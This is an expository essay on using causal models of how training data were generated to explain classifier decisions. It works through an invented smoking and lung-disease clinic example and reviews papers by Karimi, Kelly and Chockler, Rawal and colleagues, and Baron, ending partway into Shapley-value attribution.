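# Explaining machine-learning classifications with causal knowledge of how the training data were generated

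## Classifiers, the process behind their data, and causal models

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to one of several classes based on recorded facts about it. Hospitals use classifiers to flag patients at risk, banks to sort loan applications, and email providers to catch spam. The recorded facts are the features, the true class of the case is the outcome (Y), and the class that the function returns is the prediction (Ŷ). A learning algorithm fits the function to training data, which are past cases with both the features and the outcome recorded.

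The resulting function may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting them usually reveals little about why it classified a particular case as it did. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such classifications. Most of its methods need only the classifier. They vary the inputs, record the outputs, and identify which features made a difference. A smaller body of work adds knowledge of the data-generating process, meaning whatever produced the features and outcomes in the training data, including how people selected and labelled the cases. Some features cause the outcome, while others are effects of it or share a cause with it. A classifier can make good use of all of them, but a person who wants to act on an explanation needs to know how each feature is related to the outcome.

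### What fitting a classifier involves

In supervised learning, the standard case, the user has to choose several things before fitting starts. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023), a dissertation in the philosophy of science, lists them: the features and the outcome, a labelled dataset, a model class (the family of functions to search, such as random forests or neural networks) and a loss function, which specifies how much each kind of error counts. The algorithm then searches the model class for a function with a low average loss on the dataset. This average stands in for the expected loss on new cases, which is what the user cares about.

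It helps to know what the best possible function would look like. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, derives it for two classes, 0 and 1. The expected loss is an average over all the feature values x that a case might have. Since nothing ties the prediction at one x to the prediction at another, one can minimise the loss at each x separately. Write loss(ŷ, y) for the cost of predicting ŷ when the truth is y. Predicting 1 is then the better choice whenever

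P(Y=1 | X=x) ≥ [loss(1,0) − loss(0,0)] / [loss(0,1) − loss(1,1)] × P(Y=0 | X=x).

If correct predictions have zero loss and the two errors have equal loss, the fraction equals 1, and the rule is to predict class 1 when its probability is at least one half.

This rule depends on the world only through the probability of the outcome given the features, so it doesn't describe how the features came to be associated with the outcome. Hardt and Recht's opening example is a rule for guessing the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings. The rule predicts "male" up to about eight rings and "female" beyond that. It minimises error in their model of the population, but it doesn't mean that rings make a snail female.

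*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, lists four ways a correlation between X and Y can arise: X causes Y, Y causes X, a third variable causes both, or the cases entered the dataset through a selection that depended on both. The last is easy to overlook. If two diseases are unrelated in the population, but either is enough to put a person in hospital, they will be negatively correlated among hospital patients, because a patient who lacks one is more likely to have the other. A classifier fitted to hospital records can use this correlation as long as its future cases are also hospital patients.

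That proviso is what "stable" means in the claim that classifiers exploit any stable correlation. Unlike a coincidence in a small sample, which vanishes in new cases, a correlation that the data-generating process keeps producing reduces the expected loss, whatever its origin. A flexible enough algorithm with enough data will find it. Even a feature that is not itself correlated with the outcome can improve predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a loan model that uses age only to subtract age-related variation from other features, which do predict default. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

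### Smoking, stained fingers, cough and lung disease

Take an invented population of 1,000 people, half of whom smoke (S). Smoking stains the fingers (F): 80% of smokers have stained fingers, against 20% of the others, who may have got theirs from painting fences. Smoking also causes a lung disease (Y), which 40% of smokers have and 10% of non-smokers. The disease causes a cough (C). Of the ill, 90% cough; of the healthy, 20% do, for all sorts of reasons. In symbols:

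- P(S=1) = 0.5
- P(F=1 | S=1) = 0.8 and P(F=1 | S=0) = 0.2
- P(Y=1 | S=1) = 0.4 and P(Y=1 | S=0) = 0.1
- P(C=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1 | Y=0) = 0.2

A clinic records stained fingers (F), cough (C) and the eventual diagnosis. It does not ask about smoking, so the classifier has only F and C as inputs.

The best classifier follows from counting. Of the 500 people with stained fingers, 400 smoke and 100 do not, which makes 160 + 10 = 170 of them ill, or 34%. Of the 500 with clean fingers, 100 smoke and 400 do not, which makes 40 + 40 = 80 ill, or 16%. Stained fingers therefore double the probability of disease without doing anything to the lungs. The cough then goes in by Bayes' rule. This is simple here because the chance of a cough depends only on whether the person is ill:

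P(Y=1 | F=1, C=1) = (0.34 × 0.9) / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.2) = 0.306 / 0.438 ≈ 0.70.

The same sum for the other combinations fills in the rest.

| Stained fingers | Cough | People | Of whom ill | Probability of disease | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 219 | 153 | 0.70 | disease |
| no | yes | 156 | 72 | 0.46 | no disease |
| yes | no | 281 | 17 | 0.06 | no disease |
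| no | no | 344 | 8 | 0.02 | no disease |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts disease only for people who have both signs, although neither sign causes the disease.

An explanation of a classifier's decisions always depends partly on choices such as where to set the threshold. If the clinic decides that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction in Hardt and Recht's rule becomes 1/4 and the threshold drops to 0.2. The classifier then predicts positive for everyone with a cough and negative for everyone without one, so stained fingers no longer affect any decision, even though nothing about fingers, smoke or lungs has changed.

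### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The description of the population contains more than a table of probabilities, since it also fixes what causes what. A structural causal model makes that part exact. In the definition that Hardt and Recht use, it is a list of assignments, one per variable, of the form X_i := f_i(P_i, U_i). Here P_i stands for the parents of X_i, the variables in the model that directly cause it, and U_i for noise: every influence that the modeller has left out. The noise terms are independent of one another. For the invented population, let each U be a random number between 0 and 1, and write:

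- S := 1 if U_S < 0.5, otherwise 0
- F := 1 if U_F < 0.2 + 0.6·S, otherwise 0
- Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.3·S, otherwise 0
- C := 1 if U_C < 0.2 + 0.7·Y, otherwise 0

Running these four lines a thousand times will produce a population much like the one in the table. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children: S → F, S → Y and Y → C. The graph contains less information than the model because it does not specify the equations. A structural causal model is a set of assumptions about a process, so neither the model nor its graph is guaranteed to be true. Hardt and Recht treat whether such a model fits reality as a separate and difficult question.

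An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves the other lines unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into X. Suppose a public-health office dyes everybody's fingers yellow. The second line becomes F := 1, the third line stays the same, and the share of ill people remains 25%. Thus P(Y=1 | do(F=1)) = 0.25, while P(Y=1 | F=1) = 0.34. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, the conditional probability concerns cases that have X = x through natural processes, while the interventional probability concerns all cases after someone has set X to x. The two differ here because people with naturally stained fingers are mostly smokers, whereas the people with dyed fingers are the whole population.

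The two quantities differ here because smoking is a confounder, a common cause of F and Y. They can also differ without a confounder. Among people who cough, 60% are ill, but making everybody cough would leave the share who are ill at 25%, because the disease causes the cough, not the reverse. For smoking itself, P(Y=1 | S=1) and P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) are both 0.4, since nothing in the model causes S.

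Whether observing a variable and setting it give the same probabilities therefore depends on the direction of the arrows. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with two models. In the first, lack of exercise causes both excess weight and heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 1/3 among the overweight, but it would be 1/6 if everyone were made overweight. In the second, the arrow between weight and exercise is reversed, so that weight influences whether people exercise, and both probabilities are 1/6.

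*Do* statements are about a population, whereas a counterfactual is about what would have happened in one case had some variable been different. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes counterfactuals as operating at the level of the unit. An example is whether a smoker who has the disease would have had it if she had never smoked. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this formalism, gave a procedure for computing counterfactuals in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

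1. Abduction: work out what the facts imply about her noise terms. She smokes and is ill, so her U_Y must lie below 0.4, and any value below 0.4 is as likely as any other.
2. Action: set S to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with her own noise. She is ill if U_Y is below 0.1, which has probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

The result of this calculation depends on how the model represents noise. Suppose that smokers and non-smokers fall ill through unrelated weaknesses, each with its own noise term, so that one matters only if the person smokes and the other only if she does not. All the probabilities in the example stay the same, including the interventional ones. But her illness as a smoker now gives no information about the second weakness, and the answer becomes 0.10. No survey or randomised trial could distinguish these two models. This is why the definition requires equations and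 noise as well as a graph, and why counterfactual claims need more support than claims about interventions.

### The world, the training and the fitted function

So far "cause" has referred to causes in the world, such as smoke's effect on the lungs. A fitted classifier is also a causal system, since changing its inputs changes its output. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) distinguishes the predictive model f from the causal model of the world, and notes that a neural network can also have a structural causal model, with its layers and outputs as the variables. Training links the two systems, with the dataset and the algorithm as causes and the fitted function as their effect. Much confusion about explanation comes from answering a question about one of these systems with an answer about another.

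A model might predict disease for a patient because she has stained fingers and a cough, which together push the probability past the threshold. This explanation is about the fitted function, so anyone with access to the function can check it by changing an input and running it again, without any knowledge of medicine. Stained fingers and lung disease occur together because smoking causes both. That is a fact about the world, and probing the function cannot reveal it, since smoking is not among the inputs.

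The training data explain why the model uses stained fingers at all. The clinic's data covered both smokers and non-smokers but had no column for smoking, so stained fingers served as a proxy feature, one that predicts the outcome without causing it. If the clinic had recorded smoking, stained fingers would have added nothing to the prediction, because F gives no further information about Y once S is known. If every patient in the data had been a smoker, the probability of disease would have been 0.75 with a cough and 0.08 without, whether or not the patient's fingers were stained, and the best classifier would not have used stained fingers.

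Freiesleben draws a similar map with two distinctions: an explanation may concern the model or the phenomenon, and it may be associative or causal. His grid has no separate place for training, but it is useful for showing how far apart the answers can be for a single feature. These are the four answers for stained fingers:

| | About the model (Ŷ) | About the phenomenon (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 44% of people with stained fingers get a positive prediction, and none of the others do | 34% of people with stained fingers are ill, against 16% of the others |
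| Causal | Changing F from 1 to 0 reverses a positive prediction; without a cough it changes nothing | Setting F to 1 or to 0 leaves 25% of people ill |

Each entry is correct, but the two in the bottom row lead to opposite advice. Scrubbing her hands would help a person get a negative result from the clinic's software but would not make her lungs healthier. Freiesleben ties the causal question about the model to robustness, which includes whether people can game the system, and the causal question about the phenomenon to recourse, which is advice on what a person could change.

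Smoking is hard to fit into a scheme built around the model's inputs because it isn't one of them, yet it affects the classifier's predictions through the fingers and the cough. If nobody in the population had ever smoked, the number of ill people would fall from 250 to 100 and the number of positive predictions from 219 to 54. Scrubbing everyone's hands would reduce the positive predictions to zero without curing anyone.

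The word "counterfactual" makes the mix-up more likely. In XAI, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction, as in "with clean fingers, you would have been classified as healthy". Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that this is quite distinct from the causal meaning of the term. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, explain the difference using an if-then sentence. Researchers in causal inference fix the "if", such as a treatment, and estimate the "then", the outcome in the world, whereas researchers in XAI fix the "then", a desired prediction, and search for an "if" that would produce it. Because that search uses a function fitted to correlations, the change it recommends can have no effect on the actual outcome.

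The two kinds of answer can diverge in both directions. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built five small structural causal models, fitted a predictor to data from each, and compared every highlighted feature's true effect on the outcome with its score under TreeSHAP, a popular measure of how much a feature contributes to predictions. A feature caused by the outcome, like the cough, scored high but had no effect, as did a feature caused jointly by the outcome and another variable. A feature that acted on the outcome entirely through a second feature scored low because the predictor could rely on the second alone, even though changing the first would have had a large effect. A feature that shared a cause with the outcome, like the stained fingers, also scored low, but only because the common cause was among the inputs in that model. Flaxman and colleagues designed these five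 cases to bring out the contrast, so the results don't show how common it is in practice.

Most users of explanations never see the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world. By default, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, "XAI explains the model, not the world", but the field's use of terms like "reasons" and "decision factors" encourages people to read explanations as claims about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes the classifier as a model of the phenomenon and the explanation as a model of the classifier, one step further from the phenomenon. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a classifier that misrepresents the world. It can also be faithful to a classifier that captures the correlations exactly, as in the clinic example, and still leave out why they hold.

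Anyone who wants to include the causal graph in the explanation must decide how to use it. It might change the scores that an attribution method gives to fingers and cough, restrict the advice that a patient receives, or accompany an ordinary explanation as background. Some explanations may need no graph. The invented population came with a graph, but a real clinic has to find one, and different graphs can imply the same conditional independences in its records (Markov equivalence). The evidence for choosing between them may therefore have to come from experiments or from what physiologists know about smoke and tissue. The classifier gets most patients right using two features that cause nothing, and smoking seems to be the reason. The hardest question to settle is whether causal knowledge explains that accuracy or only the correlations on which it rests.

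## Formal arguments for and against requiring a causal model

Some researchers think that nobody can explain a classifier properly without a causal model, and Karimi has tried to prove it. In a March 2026 position paper, he sums up his thesis as "XAI is causality in disguise". He begins by noting that the field's metrics conflict, that several methods have failed basic sanity checks, and that there are now even surveys of the many surveys. Many researchers blame these problems on the lack of a ground truth against which to check explanations. Karimi thinks that the causal model of the system in question is that ground truth, and that the problems persist because researchers have put too little effort into finding it.

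### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts the existing methods by the questions they address. There are six, in pairs:

| Subject | Questions | What the answers consist of |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What underlying factors generate them? | Observational probabilities |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Effects of interventions |
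| A decision | Why this decision for this input? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactuals |

He then defines an answer to any of the six questions as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model implies.

According to the sufficiency theorem, a person with full access to the true model of the data-generating process can answer all six questions. Karimi assumes that the model's graph has no cycles, that there are no unmeasured confounders and that the noise variables are well defined. In the proof, the equations and the noise distribution together determine the probability of every combination of values, which answers the questions about the data. To find out how inputs affect outputs, the person follows the equations along the graph's arrows, setting variables where needed. For questions about a single decision, the person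 goes through abduction, action and prediction.

In the necessity theorem, Karimi argues that a person whose model is wrong in at least one equation or in the noise distribution will answer at least one of the six questions incorrectly. The wrong model may imply the wrong distribution of the data. If it implies the right distribution, it may still give the wrong result for an intervention, and if it gives the right results for interventions, it may give the wrong answer to a counterfactual. Karimi rules out a wrong model that answers all six questions correctly by assuming that the questions are a "separating family", meaning that for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one question has different answers.

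### How much the theorems prove

Most of the sufficiency theorem follows from Karimi's definition of a correct answer as whatever the true model implies, since anyone who has the true model can then work out the correct answers. The rest follows from the fact that a structural causal model determines observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities, which is what the formalism was designed to do. The assumption about confounders is barely needed, because anyone who has the joint distribution of the noise already knows about any hidden common cause. It matters only to people who have to learn the model from data.

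Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology. He compares the true causal model with the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible rule for a given loss. Hardly anyone ever has that classifier, but it defines what everyone is trying to approximate. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because he has no independent measure of a good explanation by which the true model could turn out to be best. In classification, one can define expected loss, and estimate it on new cases, without mentioning the optimal classifier, so it takes a derivation to show which rule minimises it. Karimi could supply a similar measure, such as how well people act on the explanations they receive, but then much less than the true model might be enough. For example, a doctor needs to know only that finger stains don't cause the disease to know that scrubbing a patient's fingers won't help her lungs.

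The definition is still useful for testing explanation methods. In a simulation, the researcher writes the causal model and so knows the true effects. This let Flaxman and colleagues score TreeSHAP against those effects.

The necessity theorem depends even more on its assumption, which is that any two different models disagree on some question. The proof is only that, since the true model is right by definition, any other model must be wrong on some question. Karimi defends the assumption for models with Markov equivalent graphs, saying that these differ in the direction of at least one arrow and that an intervention or a counterfactual will reveal the difference. But two models can also have the same graph and different equations. In the smoking example, the equation for the disease was Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.3·S. Replacing it with Y := 1 if U_Y > 0.9 − 0.3·S gives smokers and non-smokers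 the same risks as before, because U_Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The result of every intervention and every counterfactual also stays the same, because the new equation only reverses the numbering of the noise. The two models are therefore different but agree on every question about smoking, fingers, coughs or disease.

Karimi could close this small gap by treating models that differ only in such labelling as the same. A larger problem is that the theorem would then show only that exact answers to all six questions together require an exact model, not that an exact answer to any particular question does. Suppose a doctor believes that 30% of healthy people cough, when the true figure is 20%. Her model is false and she will get the distribution of the data wrong, but she may know precisely how the clinic's software reaches its predictions.

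Karimi calls his theorems a "normative ideal" and, in practice, recommends approximate models that experts and users improve step by step. He also concedes that explanations from correlations may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. His more substantial argument for causal models doesn't depend on the theorems. He says that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes, so explanations in terms of mechanisms should hold up better than explanations in terms of correlations. If a new soap removed tobacco stains, for instance, the link between stained fingers and disease would weaken, but smoking would still harm lungs. Whether real changes usually affect only one mechanism is an empirical question, so the theorems can't settle it.

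### The world's model or the classifier's

It is also unclear which model is the "true" one. In the sufficiency theorem, it is the model of the data-generating process, which for the clinic means smoke, fingers, lungs and coughs. Elsewhere in the same paper, Karimi assigns questions about data to the world's causal model and questions about internal workings to the classifier's own causal model. Someone could know everything about smoke and lungs without knowing what rule the clinic's software applies.

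David Watson had pointed to this kind of confusion in 2022, in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*. He argued that most methods in the field leave it unclear whether they are meant to explain the model or the system that it models. Karimi would presumably reply that one has to identify which of the two a question is about before answering it, and he gives examples of how to do so. But one of his examples, "Why are most successful applicants male?", shows how hard this is. He classes it as a question about the world, but if a classifier chose the successful applicants, the answer could lie in who applied, in how past employers had treated women, or in the rule that the classifier applies.

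The ambiguity also affects the proof of necessity, which uses Y for both the outcome and the prediction but works only for the outcome. Karimi argues that without causal information, nobody can say how a model turns inputs into outputs, because a hidden variable may influence both X and Y, or Y may cause X. Anyone estimating a feature's effect on the disease should worry about both possibilities. Neither can mislead a person who sets the inputs of the clinic's software and reads the prediction, because the software computes the prediction from those inputs alone.

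One can repair the theorem by putting the world and the classifier into a single causal model. For the clinic, this takes a fifth line below the four that describe the population:

Ŷ := 1 if F = 1 and C = 1, otherwise 0.

The enlarged model can answer all six questions, and it shows which lines are needed for each. Suppose the software has flagged a smoker with stained fingers, a cough and the disease. The fifth line is enough to show that it would not have flagged her if the clerk had entered clean fingers. All five lines are needed to work out whether it would have flagged her if she had never smoked. Given what happened, her fingers would still have been stained without smoking with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She would still have been ill with probability 0.25, as in the earlier calculation, and if ill she would still have coughed. If healthy, she would have coughed with probability 0.2/0.9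 ≈ 0.22. The chance of a cough is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 0.42, and the chance of both signs, and so of a positive prediction, is 0.25 × 0.42 ≈ 0.10.

Both questions are about why the software flagged her and would fall under the same heading in Karimi's scheme, but only the one about smoking requires knowledge of how the data were generated.

### Finding causes inside the classifier

The case against requiring a causal model of the world starts from the fact that anyone who can run a classifier can experiment on it directly. They can set any input to any value, keep the others fixed, and repeat the experiment on the same case as often as they like. No hidden confounder can interfere, since the experimenter controls everything on which the output depends. Doctors, by contrast, cannot observe the same woman both as a smoker and as someone who never smoked, so they need trials, assumptions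 and statistics. On this view, questions about what makes the classifier return a class are causal, but experiments on the classifier answer them completely. With access to the internals, experimenters can do the same with a network's layers. Karimi accepts this part of the argument and describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, as a successful case of causal discovery on the model itself.

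Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn this idea into exact definitions. They use a theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. In the version they adopt, developed by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, a set of facts caused an event if three conditions hold. First, the facts and the event both occurred. Second, the event would not have occurred had the facts been different, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions.

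For an image, each pixel becomes a variable with the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is masked, for instance by painting it black. The outcome is 1 if the classifier gives the masked image the same class as the original. Every pixel has an arrow to the outcome, and there are no arrows between pixels. Kelly and Chockler then define three kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that gets the original class when all the other pixels are masked. "Smallest" means that no pixel can be dropped from it.
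- A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose masking changes the class while the rest of the image stays visible.
- A complete explanation is a smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary.

The same definitions work for the clinic if masking a sign means recording it as absent. For a patient with stained fingers and a cough, the sufficient explanation consists of both signs, because neither alone gets a positive prediction. Each sign is a necessary explanation by itself, because removing it reverses the prediction. With the lower threshold of 0.2, at which the software flags everyone who coughs, the cough alone is sufficient, necessary and complete. Finding these explanations requires no knowledge of smoking, but the definitions do depend on the choice of mask. A patient with neither sign gets the same negative prediction as a fully masked patient, so the sufficient explanation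 of her result is the empty set. Kelly and Chockler accept this consequence for images too.

Their definitions don't take into account the classifier's confidence. In one of their examples, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small patch of the photograph is sufficient for that class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. They therefore add a threshold δ, and a δ-complete explanation must keep at least that fraction of the original confidence. For the washbasin, the complete explanation has a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole photograph, and the network classifies the image without those pixels as "toilet seat". A 1-complete explanation must match the original confidence exactly, which takes 82% of the washbasin image. Kelly and Chockler call the extra pixels needed for the match adjustment pixels, and in this example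 they lower the network's confidence.

Adding more of the original image to a sufficient set can change the class. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small patch is sufficient for "ladybug", but with at most 20 more pixels from the photograph the network returns "eft", a young newt. With the whole image it returns "ladybug" again. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter sufficiency, under which the class must stay the same across a range of maskings of the other pixels. They prove that if the range includes every possible input, this is the same as the "abductive explanation" of logic-based XAI, a set of feature values that guarantees the class whatever the other features are. Logic-based methods can usually compute such sets only for simple models, such as linear ones. The causal definitions apply to any classifier, but checking whether a given set satisfies them is co-NP-complete,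 so no fast general method is known or expected.

So in practice Kelly and Chockler approximate. Their program, ReX, ranks the pixels by their estimated causal influence on the class. It then adds pixels in that order to a blank image and removes the same pixels from the original, until the network assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. They ran it on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three sets of photographs (about 4,000 images from ImageNet, plus PascalVOC and ECSSD). It took about 6 seconds per image for two of the networks and 16 for Swin_t. They also ran the procedure on rankings from two established tools: LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case, and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers.

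| Source of the ranking | Average size of a sufficient set | Average size of a 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (about 4% of the image) | about 53% of the image |
| LIME | 7,037 pixels (about 14%) | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels on ResNet50, 30,465 on Swin_t | about 59% |

The networks also differed, with MobileNet generally needing more pixels for a sufficient set than the other two. A smaller sufficient set indicates a better ranking, because it contains fewer pixels that the class doesn't need. It doesn't indicate a more helpful explanation, and Kelly and Chockler explicitly don't claim that it does. When the task includes matching confidence, the three rankings perform about equally well. The individual cases are perhaps more informative than the averages. ResNet50 recognised a colobus monkey, but when the complete explanation, mostly the muzzle, was missing,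 it returned "guenon", another monkey. This shows something definite about how the network separates the two species, and Kelly and Chockler found it without using a theory about monkeys.

The usual objection is that an altered input, such as a photograph with 96% of its pixels painted black, can be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's behaviour on it may be arbitrary. Karimi makes this objection to LIME, which changes features independently of one another and so produces cases that the real process would never produce. The objection does not matter for some purposes. A security engineer wants to know about every input that could fool the system, however odd, and it is a fact about the network that adding a few pixels changes its classification to "newt". The objection is stronger if the explanation is supposed to describe how the classifier treats ordinary cases. Answering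 it requires knowing which inputs are realistic, which is a matter of probabilities. A causal graph of the process could help to establish this, but it is not the only way.

### Explaining without a causal model or an experiment

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) accepts the objection to artificial inputs but argues against requiring a causal model in experimental work, where researchers build and explain many models in quick succession. It argues that popular attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP probe a system that has learned only associations as if it could answer interventional and counterfactual questions. Others have proposed correcting SHAP with a causal model or an estimate of the full distribution of the data. The paper objects that building a causal model and estimating the distribution are both harder than training the classifier, and calls it a "non-starter" to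 require them of users in experimental work. It limits that verdict to such work, so it doesn't rule out a causal model for a hospital that will use one classifier for years.

Their alternative, RoT, doesn't change any inputs. It treats a feature as important to the extent that knowing its value helps to predict the classifier's output. In the clinic, the software flags 22% of all patients. Someone who learns only that a patient has stained fingers should raise the estimate to 44%, and someone who learns only that she coughs should raise it to 58%. RoT generalises this to many features by fitting an additive approximation to the classifier C:

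C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ_{j∈J} f_j(x_j) ), for every subset J of the features.

Here G is the starting estimate when nothing is known about the case, f_j(x_j) is the importance of feature j having the value x_j, and F converts the sum into a probability. The same functions f_j must give the best possible estimate whichever features are known. There are too many subsets of features to try them all, so the training procedure hides features at random (dropout) and penalises errors in predicting C(x) from the rest. It needs only a record of past inputs and outputs.

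This makes the method fast after the first explanation. In a test on appeals in Indian courts, the first RoT explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one less than a tenth of a millisecond, whereas SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per case. Rawal and colleagues also compared the passages each method marked as important with those human annotators had marked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.5, RoT scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. RoT's lead over SHAP is small, and agreement with annotators measures whether an explanation looks right to people, which can differ from whether it describes the classifier.

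A more telling test used classifiers designed to deceive auditors. They use race or gender to decide real cases but switch to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. RoT ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in each of ten experiments, and in every case in six of them. SHAP and LIME did so in more than 5% of cases only once. This is strong evidence that testing a classifier on freely altered inputs can mislead an auditor about its decisions on real ones. But these classifiers were rigged, and one that was not may behave much the same on real and artificial inputs.

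RoT also has difficulty with the target of explanation. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a classifier on it. RoT gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. Rawal and colleagues count the SHAP and LIME results as errors, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But age may have served this classifier as a suppressor variable, as it did in the loan model described earlier, and if so, SHAP and LIME were right about the classifier.

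RoT can also score features that the classifier never receives. Rawal and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an auditor can include race or gender even if the software has no such input. In the clinic, an auditor could include smoking. It would be highly predictive because the software flags 38% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, although changing the answer to "do you smoke?" would change no prediction. Stained fingers would be predictive as well. Because RoT makes no assumptions about causes, its scores support no conclusions about them. A researcher looking for hypotheses about lung disease would find both smoking and stained fingers on the list, with nothing to show that only smoking damages lungs.

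### When a counterfactual gives causal understanding

The dispute so far has rested on the assumption that changing an input and watching the output reveals a cause. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks when this is so. By causes he means causes of the model's output among its inputs, which he distinguishes from causes in the physical system, causal relations among the real features, and what a person is able to change. He focuses on causes because, he says, philosophers generally accept that a person understands why something happened only if she correctly believes that some particular thing caused it, so an explanation that merely feels satisfying is not enough.

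Baron takes his test for a cause from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y or its probability while all the other variables in the set are held fixed. Baron applies this test to the counterfactual explanations that XAI tools produce, and asks for two guarantees. "Basic causal certification" guarantees that the information in the explanations is always about genuine causes, and "complete causal certification" guarantees that it includes all of them.

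Baron argues that counterfactual explanations pass the basic test because each one describes a change to some inputs that alters the output. If the change affects one input, that input satisfies Woodward's definition directly. If it affects several, one can treat the group as a single variable, and an intervention on that variable alters the output while everything else stays the same.

Counterfactual explanations fail the completeness test because the tools that produce them look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Suppose that either a small rise in income or a larger change in savings would get an applicant a loan. Income and savings are both causes, but a tool that reports only the closest alternative will mention only income. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this by measuring distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or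 savings. An applicant called Alex suspects that his race decided the matter, but his explanation never mentions race, even if changing it would have reversed the decision. Rules that restrict explanations to feasible changes can have the same effect without any bad intent, since they exclude race from the start. Without complete information, Alex can't tell whether he has grounds to contest the decision. Baron proposes keeping the counterfactual method and adding a search for causes by Woodward's test.

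The argument that they fail the complete test is convincing, and it is useful to anyone who writes rules for lenders. Passing the basic test shows less than it seems to. In the clinic's software with the lower threshold, only the cough affects the output. Yet the explanation "with clean fingers and no cough, you would have been classified as healthy" describes a change that does alter the output, so fingers and cough as a group satisfy Woodward's definition. Baron calls a feature part of a cause if it is not a cause on its own but is one in conjunction with others. Stained fingers would therefore be part of the cause of a prediction to which they contribute nothing. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by requiring that no smaller set of features would do. Checking for completeness requires a lot of computation, because 20 inputs form more than a million groups, each with many possible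 values.

Stefan Buijsman, who also applies Woodward's framework to XAI, argues that a classifier is a mathematical object, so explanations of its outputs are not causal. The number 4 doesn't cause its square to be 16. If he is right, a counterfactual explanation can be true and informative without identifying any cause. Baron himself gives examples of counterfactuals without causation. If 13 had not been prime, for instance, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself, but he says mathematical objects can't be causally related. He uses the example against the idea that every true counterfactual reveals a cause, but it could also be used against his own claim that counterfactual explanations of a classifier always reveal one.

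One reply is that people want an explanation of an event, such as a clinic's computer running a program and displaying the word "disease" on a certain day. The clerk's entries were physical states of that computer, and different entries would have led to a different display, so the entries caused the display just as flipping a switch causes a light to turn on. The function is an abstract description of what the computer does. Buijsman could answer that this description alone explains the classification. Any other computer that ran the program correctly would produce the same class from the same inputs, so the details of the machine are irrelevant and the explanation rests on a fact about a function.

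The doubt about whether a classifier's inputs cause its outputs has limited consequences, since Buijsman doesn't conclude that outputs have no explanation, and Baron reports that the two of them make similar recommendations. Buijsman draws on Woodward's account of explanation, in which a generalisation has to show how the output would vary with the inputs, and would replace today's counterfactual explanations with ones built on such generalisations. For example, "The software flags a patient if and only if she has both signs" tells a patient more than a single counterfactual does, and it is equally true whether the link between signs and prediction is causal or mathematical. The doubt is a bigger problem for Karimi's thesis. If a classifier's workings are mathematical, then only questions about the data, and about decisions that affect the world, are really causal questions.

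## Feature attributions computed from an assumed causal graph

An attribution method divides a prediction among the classifier's features and gives each feature a number for its contribution. One of the most popular ways to divide it is the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the prediction is what they earn together. To find a feature's share, one adds the features one at a time, notes how much the expected prediction changes when that feature arrives, and averages the change over every possible order:

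φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and S is a set of features that might come before feature i in an ordering. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket uses v(S), the expected prediction when one knows only the features in S.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

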